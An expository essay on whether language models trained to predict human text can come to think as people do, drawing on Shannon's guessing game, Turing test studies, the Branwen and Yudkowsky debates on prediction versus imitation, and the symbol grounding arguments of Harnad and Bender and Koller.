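# Can imitating human writing reproduce human thinking? The limits of learning intelligence from text

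## The claim, and what would count as imitating thought

A language model is a neural network that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, most of it by people, adjusting the network until it predicts the next piece of text well. Systems built this way now write essays and computer programs and hold long conversations, which has revived the old question of how much of human thought is contained in language.

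The claim is that writing is a product of thinking, so a system that learns the patterns of writing well enough also learns some of the patterns of thinking. The dispute is over how much of thinking it can learn this way. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that it can learn a lot. They start with number words. Hardly anyone could invent these alone, but anyone who learns a language that has them picks them up, and people without them struggle to represent exact quantities even when everyone around them counts. A language holds thousands of these ready-made abstractions, and people use it to pass on everything from recipes to scientific findings. They conclude that a network that gets good at predicting all of this ends up with a model of the world as people see it, including what causes what.

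"The thinking that produced the text" is a loose phrase, though. A great many people wrote the text, so whatever a model recovers doesn't belong to any one mind. What people write also depends on more than their thinking. A table of tide times, for example, depends on the moon as well as on whoever compiled it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that a system that learns from human text could in principle infer physics that no writer understood, but treats the effect as small enough to neglect in practice.

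### How developers train a language model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads and predicts. A token is usually a word or part of one. OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and in ordinary web text a token averages a little under five characters (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*).

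Training then repeats one step. The network receives a sequence of tokens from a real document and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the document, then slightly adjusts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to make that token more probable. Meta trained its small model Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens this way. To produce text, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and predicts again.

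The penalty for one prediction is the token's surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two bits, and certainty costs nothing. The loss is the average surprisal per token, and training lowers it. Here is a five-token sentence with made-up probabilities:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Surprisal (bits) |
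|---|---|---|
| She | 1/16 | 4 |
| put | 1/64 | 6 |
| the | 1/4 | 2 |
| kettle | 1/128 | 7 |
| on | 1/2 | 1 |

The surprisals add up to 20 bits, so the loss is 20/5 = 4 bits per token. Now put the sentence "Maria wanted tea" in front, and suppose that the model responds by raising "kettle" from 1/128 to 1/4 and leaves the rest alone. That token costs 2 bits instead of 7, the total falls to 15 and the loss to 3. Did the model use a fact about how people make tea? Perhaps. But a network that had merely registered that "tea" and "kettle" turn up near each other could score exactly as well on this sentence. (Whether that kind of shortcut can hold up over trillions of tokens is what the argument that prediction forces understanding is about.)

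Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, a base model may continue with five more, because people write lists of questions. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers train it further on chosen examples of good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts instead of copying anyone's text, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score well. The score may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check of whether a program runs or a sum is correct.

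### Shannon's guessing game

*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, a 1951 paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon, gave the prediction task to a person. The person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, with the space counted as a twenty-seventh letter. After a wrong guess, Shannon supplied the right character and the person went on to the next. The guesser got 89 of 129 characters right, or 69%, and most of the errors fell at the beginnings of words and syllables. The passage described a dim room with a small oblong reading lamp on a desk. After the letters R, E and A, the guesser got the next ten characters right, completing "reading" and spelling "lamp", with a space after each. As in the kettle problem, knowing about rooms would help here, and so would knowing that "lamp" often follows "reading". Shannon credited speakers with an enormous implicit knowledge of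 the statistics of their language.

In a second version, the person kept guessing each letter until they got it right, and needed only one guess for 79 of 102 characters. From a larger set of such trials, Shannon estimated that each new letter of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for a reader who can see the previous 100 letters. It would carry 4.76 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely.

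Scheibner and colleagues write that training a language model essentially optimises its performance at this game. They scored four openly available models on web text. With 100 characters of context, the models' results fell within Shannon's range, and they kept improving with more context, up to about 10,000 characters. In the one model the researchers trained themselves, short-range prediction levelled off early while long-range prediction improved much more slowly. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 (a model OpenAI released in 2020), similarly proposes that networks learn memorised and superficial patterns first and general rules such as arithmetic later.

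Shannon's paper also contains a thought experiment that is more relevant to this question than the numbers. Shannon imagined replacing every letter the person guessed correctly with a dash. An identical twin who guessed in exactly the same way could restore the full passage from the result. Shannon then replaced the twin with a list, made in advance, of the person's guess after every possible run of *N* letters. Nobody could compile this list for long runs (15 letters would require about 3 × 10²¹ entries), but in principle it would return every guess the person would make, and few people would say that it thinks.

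### Output, content and procedure

"Imitating thought" can mean three things. A model matches a person in output when it produces what the person would produce, in content when it holds internally the information about the world that the person held, and in procedure when it reaches its output by the steps that a person uses. Shannon's list matches only in output.

In a workbook problem, three boxes hold twelve eggs each, five eggs break, and pupils must find how many are whole. The teacher's solution multiplies 3 by 12 to get 36 and subtracts 5 to get 31. One pupil has copied dozens of these solutions and noticed that multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third is always marked correct. He matches the teacher's output but not the content, because he isn't thinking about eggs. If the problem mentioned five hens looking on instead of five broken eggs, he would subtract the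 hens. A second pupil pictures the boxes, puts all the broken eggs in the last one, and counts up twelve, twenty-four, and seven more. She matches the content, since she knows everything about the situation that the teacher knows and would not subtract the hens, but she doesn't match the procedure because she never multiplies. A third pupil multiplies and subtracts because she sees what each step does to the eggs, so she matches the output, content and procedure. If she slips and writes 3 × 12 = 34, she still matches the procedure but no longer the output, which is a reason not to treat the three as successive levels that each require the one before.

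The teacher probably saw "31" at a glance and wrote out the steps for the pupils' benefit. A pupil who reproduces those steps perfectly has matched the printed solution, but may not have matched how the teacher got the answer.

Whether two systems use the same procedure also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared, so any claim about procedure has to specify the level. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes work by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A person would count characters or see the margin coming. The network represents its running character count as a position on a spiral-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and in effect rotates one such curve against another to compare the count with the length of the line. The essay argues that human neurons probably do things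 at least as strange while their owner is "just counting". Two systems can both compare the count with the line length and have nothing in common below that level.

The same essay distinguishes what training rewards from what the trained system does internally. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person working on a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, the remark that a language model "only predicts the next word" describes its training without establishing what the model does internally. The distinction by itself also gives no reason to expect humanlike thinking.

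### Ability and likeness

A pocket calculator is better at long division than any human, but it doesn't think like one. Ability and likeness to human thought are different properties, and the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) measures likeness. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

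Turing recognised that a machine might think in its own way and still fail to imitate a man, just as a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not worry anyone if some machine does pass. One of his sample exchanges illustrates the point, whether or not he intended it to. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the respondent waits about 30 seconds and replies 105621 instead of the correct sum, 105721.

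(Writers often give 70% as Turing's pass mark. As *Who are you?* (2026) notes, it belongs to a separate forecast: that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.)

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 five-minute rounds of the three-party game with 284 people. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of its games when its instructions told it to play a shy, slangy 19-year-old who mostly answers in under five words and has no "expansive world knowledge", but in only 36% when the instructions said just to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona roughly doubled the model's success rate without changing its abilities. Part of the task was to hide those abilities, because a witness's ignorance was among the most reliable signs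 that interrogators used to identify the human. Only about 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, fooled interrogators 23% of the time.

The result has mostly held up since. According to Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026), the study appeared in *PNAS* in May 2026, with GPT-5 among the systems that passed. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that some models passed a 15-minute replication by a narrower margin, and that another attempt at the three-party game got the opposite result. These results provide little evidence about whether the models think as people do, but they show that a model can learn enough of human manners from text for a short conversation.

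Training on text pushes a model to match what people write, including their mistakes. If people usually misspell a word in some kind of document, the model lowers its loss by predicting the misspelling, and it would do worse by predicting the correct spelling.

### Why today's products are poor tests of text alone

Asking a current chatbot hard questions would not settle whether imitating human writing can reproduce human thinking, because most of these products have learned from much more than text. Many also train on images, and some on sound or video. The Decoder reports one reason for going beyond text, from researchers at Meta and New York University who regard text as a lossy compression of reality and say that good text is running out. Post-training then adds human ratings and checked answers. When such a system solves a new geometry problem, its success might come from the prose it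 trained on, the diagrams it trained on, or the thousands of attempts that a checker scored.

Lupyan and colleagues acknowledge that models need some supervised training after pretraining, but they describe it as relatively small and as effective only on top of a large base model. This is a fair defence of the importance of text, but it doesn't show that the base model already has the finished model's abilities. A small amount of training can make a large difference, and reinforcement learning on checked answers can reward reasoning steps that no writer wrote down.

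Some models provide cleaner evidence about what can be learned from text, though they are generally weaker than commercial products. The original GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token of text. Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model without any post-training. Researchers also train small models on amounts of language closer to what a child receives.

### What each kind of evidence can show

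Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to over-interpret. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) discusses Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people find the missing figure in a grid of shapes. Other researchers rewrote the puzzles as grids of digits, and language models did about as well as people. Similar scores on these puzzles don't show that the models solved them as people do, because different computations can produce the same answers. A high average can also hide failure on the condition that a psychologist designed the experiment to test. Shah and colleagues therefore want tests on which competing theories of the human process predict different mistakes. Failures also need careful interpretation, because small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answers.

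Surprisal offers a finer measure of behaviour, since people tend to slow down at words to which a model assigns low probability. But larger models do not necessarily predict human reading times better than smaller ones, so a model can apparently get better at predicting text without becoming more like a human reader.

A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many current models write out before answering, is weaker evidence of the procedure a model follows than it seems. Shah and colleagues cite work showing that the written reasons can omit what decided the answer, and that the network's internal activity can already contain information about the answer before the model writes any reasoning.

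To learn what information a model holds, researchers have to examine its internal activity. They can use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from that activity. If the probe works, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the activity and checking whether the output changes accordingly. These tests are unusually clean in models trained on records of board games, because the true position is known at every move, though a board has far fewer facts and stricter rules than the world that prose describes. Comparisons with brain recordings are harder to interpret, because a network's layers do not correspond neatly to functions such as working memory, and similar activity does not necessarily mean similar steps.

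People blind from birth provide another kind of evidence. They cannot have learned about colour by sight, so what they know about it shows how much language can convey about a sense someone lacks. But they have touch, hearing and a body, which a text-only model does not. Theoretical arguments can show what a perfect predictor would have to compute, or what no amount of text could settle, but not what a particular finite network has learned.

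Only experiments that change what a model learns from and hold the rest of its training fixed can tie an ability to text itself. Shah and colleagues regard a humanlike result in a single model as proof of possibility at most, and look to such comparisons for explanation. These experiments are expensive, so researchers mostly run them on small models, and the results may not hold for larger ones. The biggest commercial systems avoid this size problem, but their successes show only what text can do in combination with everything else that went into them, such as images, ratings and checked answers. Their failures may reveal more about text, because if all of these together did not produce an ability, text alone at that scale probably did not either, unless post-training suppressed something the base model could do.

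## What a perfect predictor of text would have to compute

Suppose a program gave every possible next token exactly the probability with which it follows the text so far. Its loss would still not be zero. If writers at some point in a sentence choose "big" half the time and "large" the other half, and nothing earlier shows which, then the word costs even this program one bit. Information theory splits the average loss of any predictor into two parts:

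average loss = *H* + *D*

*H* is the entropy of the text, the surprise that remains after a predictor has used every pattern in it. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise from giving probabilities that differ from the true ones, and it reaches zero only when the predictor's probabilities are exactly right. Training can lower *D* but not *H*. The best-known argument that prediction requires understanding concerns what a network would have to compute to reduce *D* to zero. Most of the disagreement is about how close a real network gets to zero and which of those computations it leaves out.

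### From spelling to reasoning

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen describes the order in which a model would learn, with a rough loss in bits per character at each stage. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over the 256 possible values of a byte, giving a loss of 8 bits per character. Once it has learned that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space comes about every five characters, the loss falls to around 5. Learning real words, plurals and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4, although the output is still gibberish. The model next learns which words tend to appear together, such as nautical terms in sea stories or "Washington" near "Jefferson", and the loss drops a little below 3. At about 2 bits, it has begun to use words like "after" and can write "Jefferson was President after Washington", though it occasionally reverses the names. Each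 stage takes longer than the last and reduces the loss by less.

Branwen's next example is the pronoun in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that picks "he" or "she" by coin toss has a loss of one bit on that choice, and a model that always gets it right has a loss of zero. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character, yet any human reader would notice the mistake. Later errors add even less to the loss. For example, a character who is alive in one sentence might be dead ten sentences later, ice cream might melt in the freezer, or a dozen schemers at a dinner party might act on motives that don't fit what they know. Branwen estimates that errors like these add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

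In 2020 Branwen put human readers' prediction error at about 0.7 bits per character and that of the best models at the time more than 0.4 bits higher. Such models have little left to gain from spelling, grammar and topic, so closing the rest of the gap requires knowledge of facts and causes, and the ability to reason. Branwen argues that to predict the next character of every string as well as a person can, a model would have to understand what the person understands.

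Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the same point about causes. Text is a shadow of the processes that produced it, and learning to predict the shadow means learning to predict those processes. A football report depends on the match, and a recipe depends on what eggs do when they get hot. This is a claim about content more than procedure, since a model could learn what eggs do without learning it as a cook does. An early result fits it, on a small scale. As The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* recounts, the researcher Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character of reviews and found that it had become very good at telling angry reviews from happy ones. Nobody had asked for this. An angry reviewer uses different words from a happy one, so keeping track of the mood lowered the loss. (Mood is a cheap regularity, though. It affects a large share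 of the words in a review, which is not true of most reasoning.)

### One token in a proof

In a proof of 1,000 tokens, one word, "even" or "odd", might be the only token that depends on following the argument. A model could predict the other 999 from grammar and the stock phrases of mathematics. If the right word is "even", a model that can't follow the argument would give it a probability of 0.5, while a model that can follow it would give it 0.99.

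- Surprisal without following the argument: −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit
- Surprisal when following it: −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.01 bits
- Saving: about 0.99 bits, or 0.001 bits per token over the whole proof

Grammar and topic permit both words, so if the proof is new and offers no shortcut, a program can make this saving only by reasoning. A perfect predictor would have to do that reasoning, because a program that still gives "even" a probability of 0.5 has not brought *D* to zero.

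A real network gains very little from following the proof, because doing so saves only 0.001 bits per token. It could save as much by raising the probability it gives each of fifty routine words from 0.500 to 0.507. And if thousands of web pages reproduce the proof, a network that has memorized the text saves the same 0.99 bits without following the argument.

The small average makes the problem look a bit worse than it is. During training, each token changes the weights roughly in proportion to the probability the model did not give it, so a word predicted at 0.5 has about fifty times the effect of a word predicted at 0.99. As the model becomes nearly certain of the easy words, more of the remaining change comes from hard words like "even". But the model can't become certain of an arbitrary choice, such as between "big" and "large", so those words keep moving the weights in both directions,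 and training has to pick up the signal from the proof despite that noise.

Memorising has limits too. Branwen guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space needed for a general method of addition, so memorising works better early in training. But there are 8.1 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers. As the training text includes more sums, a table of memorised sums has to grow while the method stays the same size, and eventually the method takes up less space. This reasoning applies to skills that predicting text requires very often and in varied forms. For rare problems, Branwen concedes, there may be too few examples for a network to do better than memorise the answers.

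### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can demand more ability than writing it did, so a network trained to predict human writing could become more capable than the people who wrote it.

Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their two prime factors, and one line reads "8051, 83, 97". The writer could pick two primes and multiply them, but the predictor sees 8051 first and has to find the factors. A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. Yudkowsky's second example is a hash, a function that scrambles a text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover it. Anyone can publish a hash followed by the original text, but predicting that page would require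 recovering the text from the hash. A more ordinary example is the results section of a scientific paper, where the predictor has to work out in advance what the researchers learned by measuring.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors can write case notes about a new disease without understanding it. They might record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later spiked a fever. To predict such notes accurately across many patients, a network would need something like a theory of the disease.

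Much of the extra difficulty comes from the order of the words. If the two primes came before their product, the predictor would only have to multiply. Tom Shlomi, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, points out that ordinary writing often gives an outcome first and then the events that led to it, so a predictor must often infer causes from their effects.

Yudkowsky concludes that human ability doesn't limit how capable the network can become, because the loss still rewards better prediction after the network has surpassed the writers. He also concludes that a network that gets good at a task so different from being a person, and so much harder, probably won't think as people do. He compares the network to an actress who works out which mistakes a man would make and then makes them on stage, without being prone to them herself. *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*,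 an online supplement to Yudkowsky's later book with Soares, extends the point to many roles, arguing that a system can learn to act like any of us on request without becoming much like a human.

The first conclusion is sound as a claim about what training rewards. A commenter called titotal objected that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to play human chess, and that Stockfish, a program built to win, would easily beat it. That may well be so, but it shows that copying is an inefficient way to build a strong chess program, not that a model can't surpass the players it copies. Researchers have built chess models that do surpass them.

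The second conclusion needs more support than Yudkowsky gives it. A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* observes that an argument that networks think differently from people depends on their task being different, and that showing the task is harder adds little. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the original comments that people also face prediction tasks of unlimited difficulty. According to one influential theory, brains learn by constantly predicting their next sensory input, which Astral Codex Ten calls a very close but not exact analogue of next-token prediction. Kulveit's example is the analysis that led to the detection of the Higgs boson, which required physicists to model how a vast number of particle collisions would affect a set of detectors. He argues that, without limits on computation, predicting sensory input is as hard as predicting the internet,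 and that it evidently produced human thinking. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the idea of a ceiling.

Kulveit looks instead at the limits on each system's data, computation and design, which can push a network towards human methods or away from them. He gives the example of a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, and so writes 52 − 37 = 25. Running the child's faulty method is the way to predict the answers to thousands of such sums with the least computation. No simple computation predicts a random slip of the pen, and a bounded network would waste capacity by trying. Limited capacity therefore favours copying a human procedure where the procedure is simple and leaves regular traces in the text. A network that worked like Yudkowsky's actress, who knows the right answer and separately works out the wrong one, would need more computation.

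### Working in order to predict people, or by way of it

Yudkowsky ends his essay by saying that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators. These three words often describe different things. Training makes the network a predictor. Other researchers use "simulator" for the loop that generates text from the network's predictions, continuing a document as some writer might have. Whether the network is an imitator, in the sense of using the same procedures as people, depends on what happens inside it. According to the later review, Yudkowsky conflates two claims here, because he shows that the training task is prediction and then states what the trained systems are.

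In his reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, put the question better by asking whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *via* predicting what a person would say. He proposed asking the model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then asking it to predict a person reasoning step by step about how the story will turn out. If the forecast with the reasoning is better, the steps helped the model reach the right answer for the same reasons that they help people. If the direct forecast is better, the model has its own way of forecasting, perhaps from patterns in thousands of news stories that no reader could keep in mind.

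Christiano expected each method to do better in some ways. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a model near the limit of prediction would be clever in order to predict people and would have almost no use for their written steps. But he thought models would transform the economy long before that limit, so experiments have to settle the question. If the written steps worked better, that would be evidence only of a coarse match between the model's procedure and people's, because each step is a string of predictions and the comparison can't show how the network makes them.

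### Expecting a remark and making it

A person's brain predicts the coming sounds when she listens to speech, and sends commands to her mouth when she speaks. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, points out that these are separate operations and that no simple rule converts one into the other. In pretraining, however, training on text where the next letter is "a" directly makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour.

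According to Byrnes, people imitate one another because they want to. A teenager who sees someone she admires on a skateboard may take up skateboarding, and she may be put off it if she despises the skateboarder. She can predict what skateboarders do equally well in both cases. A base model copies people without any such motive, because its training produces copying.

The difference matters for thinking because people use their predictions of others in their own reasoning. If Alice expects Bob to say, wrongly, that 52 − 37 is 25, she can get ready to correct him. A base model that expects the text to say 25 writes 25. The computation behind the prediction may be elaborate, and some of it may even represent the right answer, but the model still outputs what it predicts the text will say. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) argues that this makes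 a model's abilities hard to measure. Many thousands of people with widely varying knowledge wrote the training text, so much of the training task is working out which abilities *not* to show. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it inferred that the document's author lacked it.

To tell these apart, nost recommends giving a model some further training on the task before testing it. His evidence is now dated, but it shows the size of the effect. GPT-3, prompted with a few solved examples, did about as well on most of a set of standard tasks as a model 500 times smaller that had received such training.

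Byrnes's distinction leads him to claim that 99% of the explanation for a current model's skilful output is that people would write something like it in similar circumstances, and that post-training supplies the other 1%. He supports this with invented but, he thinks, plausible chances of a model producing a correct answer to a hard proof problem. They are 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI ratings and 30% after reinforcement learning on checked answers. Measured in bits, pretraining accounts for 156 of the 164 gained, or 95%. But a large part of those 156 bits comes from learning to produce sentences and mathematical notation at all, which an untrained network can't do. Someone who needs the proof will care more that post-training raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 30%. Byrnes also warns that the 99% figure could stop being true if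 developers scale up reinforcement learning far enough.

### A perfect prediction need not be true

If a document on today's web begins "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", the next words are probably a statement that no cure exists or an advertisement for a supplement. Even if a network had somehow worked out a cure, writing it here would be a bad prediction because no document contains it, and more training would make the network less likely to write it. Starting with "From a medical textbook of 2060" doesn't help much, because the people who write such openings today are writing fiction. Post-training on questions and answers changes the kind of document the network continues, but the people who wrote the example answers didn't know the cure either.

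A perfect predictor of text would match what people write, but it would not need to know everything. Early in training, learning to match the text is nearly the same as learning the truth. Most of what people write about capital cities, for example, is correct, so learning the facts is the quickest way to predict it. Later, more of the remaining improvement comes from learning the particular ways in which people are ignorant, mistaken or off topic.

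This is consistent with Yudkowsky's examples. If a journal has printed the result of a drug trial, a network lowers its loss by predicting that result from the description of the methods. Training rewards an inference when a document confirms it and the earlier words hadn't already revealed it. Learning to answer a question that nobody has answered in writing doesn't lower the loss, unless it also helps the network with questions that somebody has answered. Whether skill carries over in this way depends on how networks generalise, which the definition of a perfect predictor doesn't settle. Even a perfect match to the text doesn't guarantee a correct account of the minds behind it, because different accounts can predict the same words. Some researchers have developed this point into proofs about meaning.

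### What a bounded network picks up

With that restriction, Branwen's conclusion holds for a perfect predictor, which would have to draw every inference that improves prediction of the text, by whatever method. A real network finishes training with *D* still above zero, and its abilities depend on which part of *D* training has removed.

Average loss is a poor guide to whether a model understands what human readers do. Ward A, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing the model cares whether it predicts "Kenya", but the loss counts "rainy" and "capital" just as heavily. A model can therefore match the human average by predicting unimportant words better than people do and important ones worse. The small open models that Scheibner and colleagues scored already fall within Shannon's range for human readers, yet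 nobody concludes that they understand everything a reader does. Branwen's argument requires the much stronger condition that a model equal people on *every* string.

nost accepts nearly all of Branwen's case. More computing and more text will keep lowering the loss, possibly all the way to *H*, and a model that had found every pattern in the text would have a large share of human abilities. (It would have to be able to write a textbook on étale cohomology, for example, or improvise every part in a debate between the world's leading economists.) His doubt is about the rate. A noticeable gain in intelligence might take ten times as much training, or it might take 10¹⁰⁰ times as much. The abilities people care about might nearly all lie in the last sliver of loss above *H*, in differences too small to tell from sampling noise. An ability that matters at one token in ten billion, for instance,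 would usually not come up at all in a test set of a billion tokens.

Branwen had worried about this too, and says the argument always felt like a magic trick. Branwen's concern was that there might not be enough text, or that networks might spend all their capacity on surface facts and never get to reasoning. GPT-3's abilities removed that doubt. nost wasn't persuaded that GPT-3 was fundamentally smarter than GPT-2, and predicted that larger models wouldn't be either, though he no longer stood by all of the draft when he published it. Models have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't settle which of them was right. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* reports that an old Llama model, asked how many faces each half of a cube has after a cut, answered three, and that a modern model gets it right. The modern model was trained with reinforcement learning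 as well as on more text, so the comparison can't show that a lower loss on text made the difference.

The difficulty of a task also shows little about a player who is far from mastering it. Christiano illustrates this with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in a sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a player who picks at random still wins a third of the time without decrypting anything. Similarly, a network that reads "8051" can lower its loss without factoring the number, by expecting a two-digit number that ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Once "83" has appeared, the network only has to divide 8051 by 83 to get "97".

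Two learners can also solve the same prediction problem in different ways. Branwen has since conjectured, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, that human brains generalise better than existing networks because they learn in very large steps from small, varied sets of experience, have far more capacity than they need, and memorise little. If so, the gap between networks and people comes partly from how networks learn, and more text would not necessarily close it.

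One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* relays an objection from the AI researcher Yann LeCun that even a model far better than people at predicting the next token may be unable to generate a long text. This doesn't apply to a perfect predictor, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If every factor is right, the product is too, and essays drawn from such a predictor would be as coherent as real ones. But in a real network, small errors can build up. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal mistake, a 1,000-token proof would contain no fatal mistake only 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token proof less than once in 20,000 attempts.

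These figures apply to a network that never recovers from a mistake. A person working through a proof often recovers by noticing that a line looks wrong and going back. A network could learn to do this from text that shows people catching their own errors, but writers usually delete their false starts.

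## What text leaves undetermined about meaning and reasoning

When a writer deletes a false start, readers of the finished text can't recover that piece of reasoning. Much of what a writer means is also missing from the page. The message "It's here" might refer to a parcel or a taxi. The flatmate who receives it knows which, but even a program that predicted text perfectly would have only the two words. How much of meaning and reasoning do words leave undetermined, however many of them a learner reads?

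### Words that lead only to other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as people have deciphered ancient scripts, but someone with no first language could not. Harnad concluded that at least some words need grounding, a connection to what they refer to that doesn't depend on other words, and he proposed that the senses supply it.

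Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets out their premises. A language model trains only on linguistic form, the observable marks of language. Meaning is the relation between those marks and what people intend to communicate with them, and the marks alone aren't enough to learn that relation. They conclude that a language model can't learn meaning.

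Bender and Koller's best-known illustration has two people living on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns over time to predict how one islander will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks the other islander, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't give useful advice, because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

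A current chatbot can give sensible advice in reply to that message, which counts against the story as a prediction about output. But the octopus had heard only two islanders chatting, while the web text that chatbots learn from contains a lot of advice about bears. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) separates two claims in the argument. The first is that a system trained only on text lacks understanding, which is true almost by definition if understanding a word means picking out the thing it refers to. Bender and Koller's bolder claim is that such a system can't even emulate understanding.

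Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the definition in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that a large part of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. For example, to know what "uncle" means is to know that an uncle is a parent's brother and therefore has a niece or nephew. People don't learn this from how uncles look, but text describes many such relations.

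Relations among words can't settle everything, though. Suppose every document ever written had "left" and "right" swapped. British drivers would keep to the right, most people would write with their left hands, and the words would fit together exactly as well as before. A model trained on the swapped text would differ from an ordinary one only in exchanging two labels, and nothing in either collection of text would show which hand people actually call left. A person can settle that by looking. The gap is a narrow one, because the model could still answer written questions about left and right as people do. (Colour words raise the same issue, and there researchers have evidence from blind people.)

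In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen question whether speakers need their own connection to the world for their words to refer to things in it. Philosophers have long pointed out that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because the word has a history of use in a community that includes people who can. The words in a training corpus have that history too, so Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may refer. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy published a rejoinder in June 2026 from the internalist view that meaning is in the speaker's head. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, not much follows about thinking, because someone who refers to elms this way may know only that they are trees.

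The philosophy section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large models, concluded that scepticism about their future understanding "may be premature". It wasn't obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding, but nobody had given a definitive reason why they couldn't. Since then, more precise work has divided the question using an old distinction between linguistic meaning, which an expression keeps from one occasion to the next, and speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to convey with it on a particular occasion. A model could get the linguistic meaning of "it's here" exactly right without knowing that the speaker meant a parcel had arrived.

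### When text shows that two expressions are equivalent

Merrill and colleagues studied linguistic meaning, starting from another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a system reads a great deal of computer code and has to work out what the code does. Source code doesn't show its outputs, but programmers also write tests. A test might set x = 3 and then assert that x == 3, and programmers generally expect their assertions to hold. A system that read enough of these tests could begin to work out what setting a variable does. Ordinary language contains similar clues, since people have some bias towards saying true things. A reader of "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" can infer that the two descriptions refer to one animal.

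To see how far such clues could go, Merrill and colleagues gave an idealised learner more information than any corpus contains. The learner can check, always correctly, whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must build a representation of each expression using a finite number of these checks. It succeeds if a second program can determine from the representations alone whether two expressions are equal in any context where both make sense.

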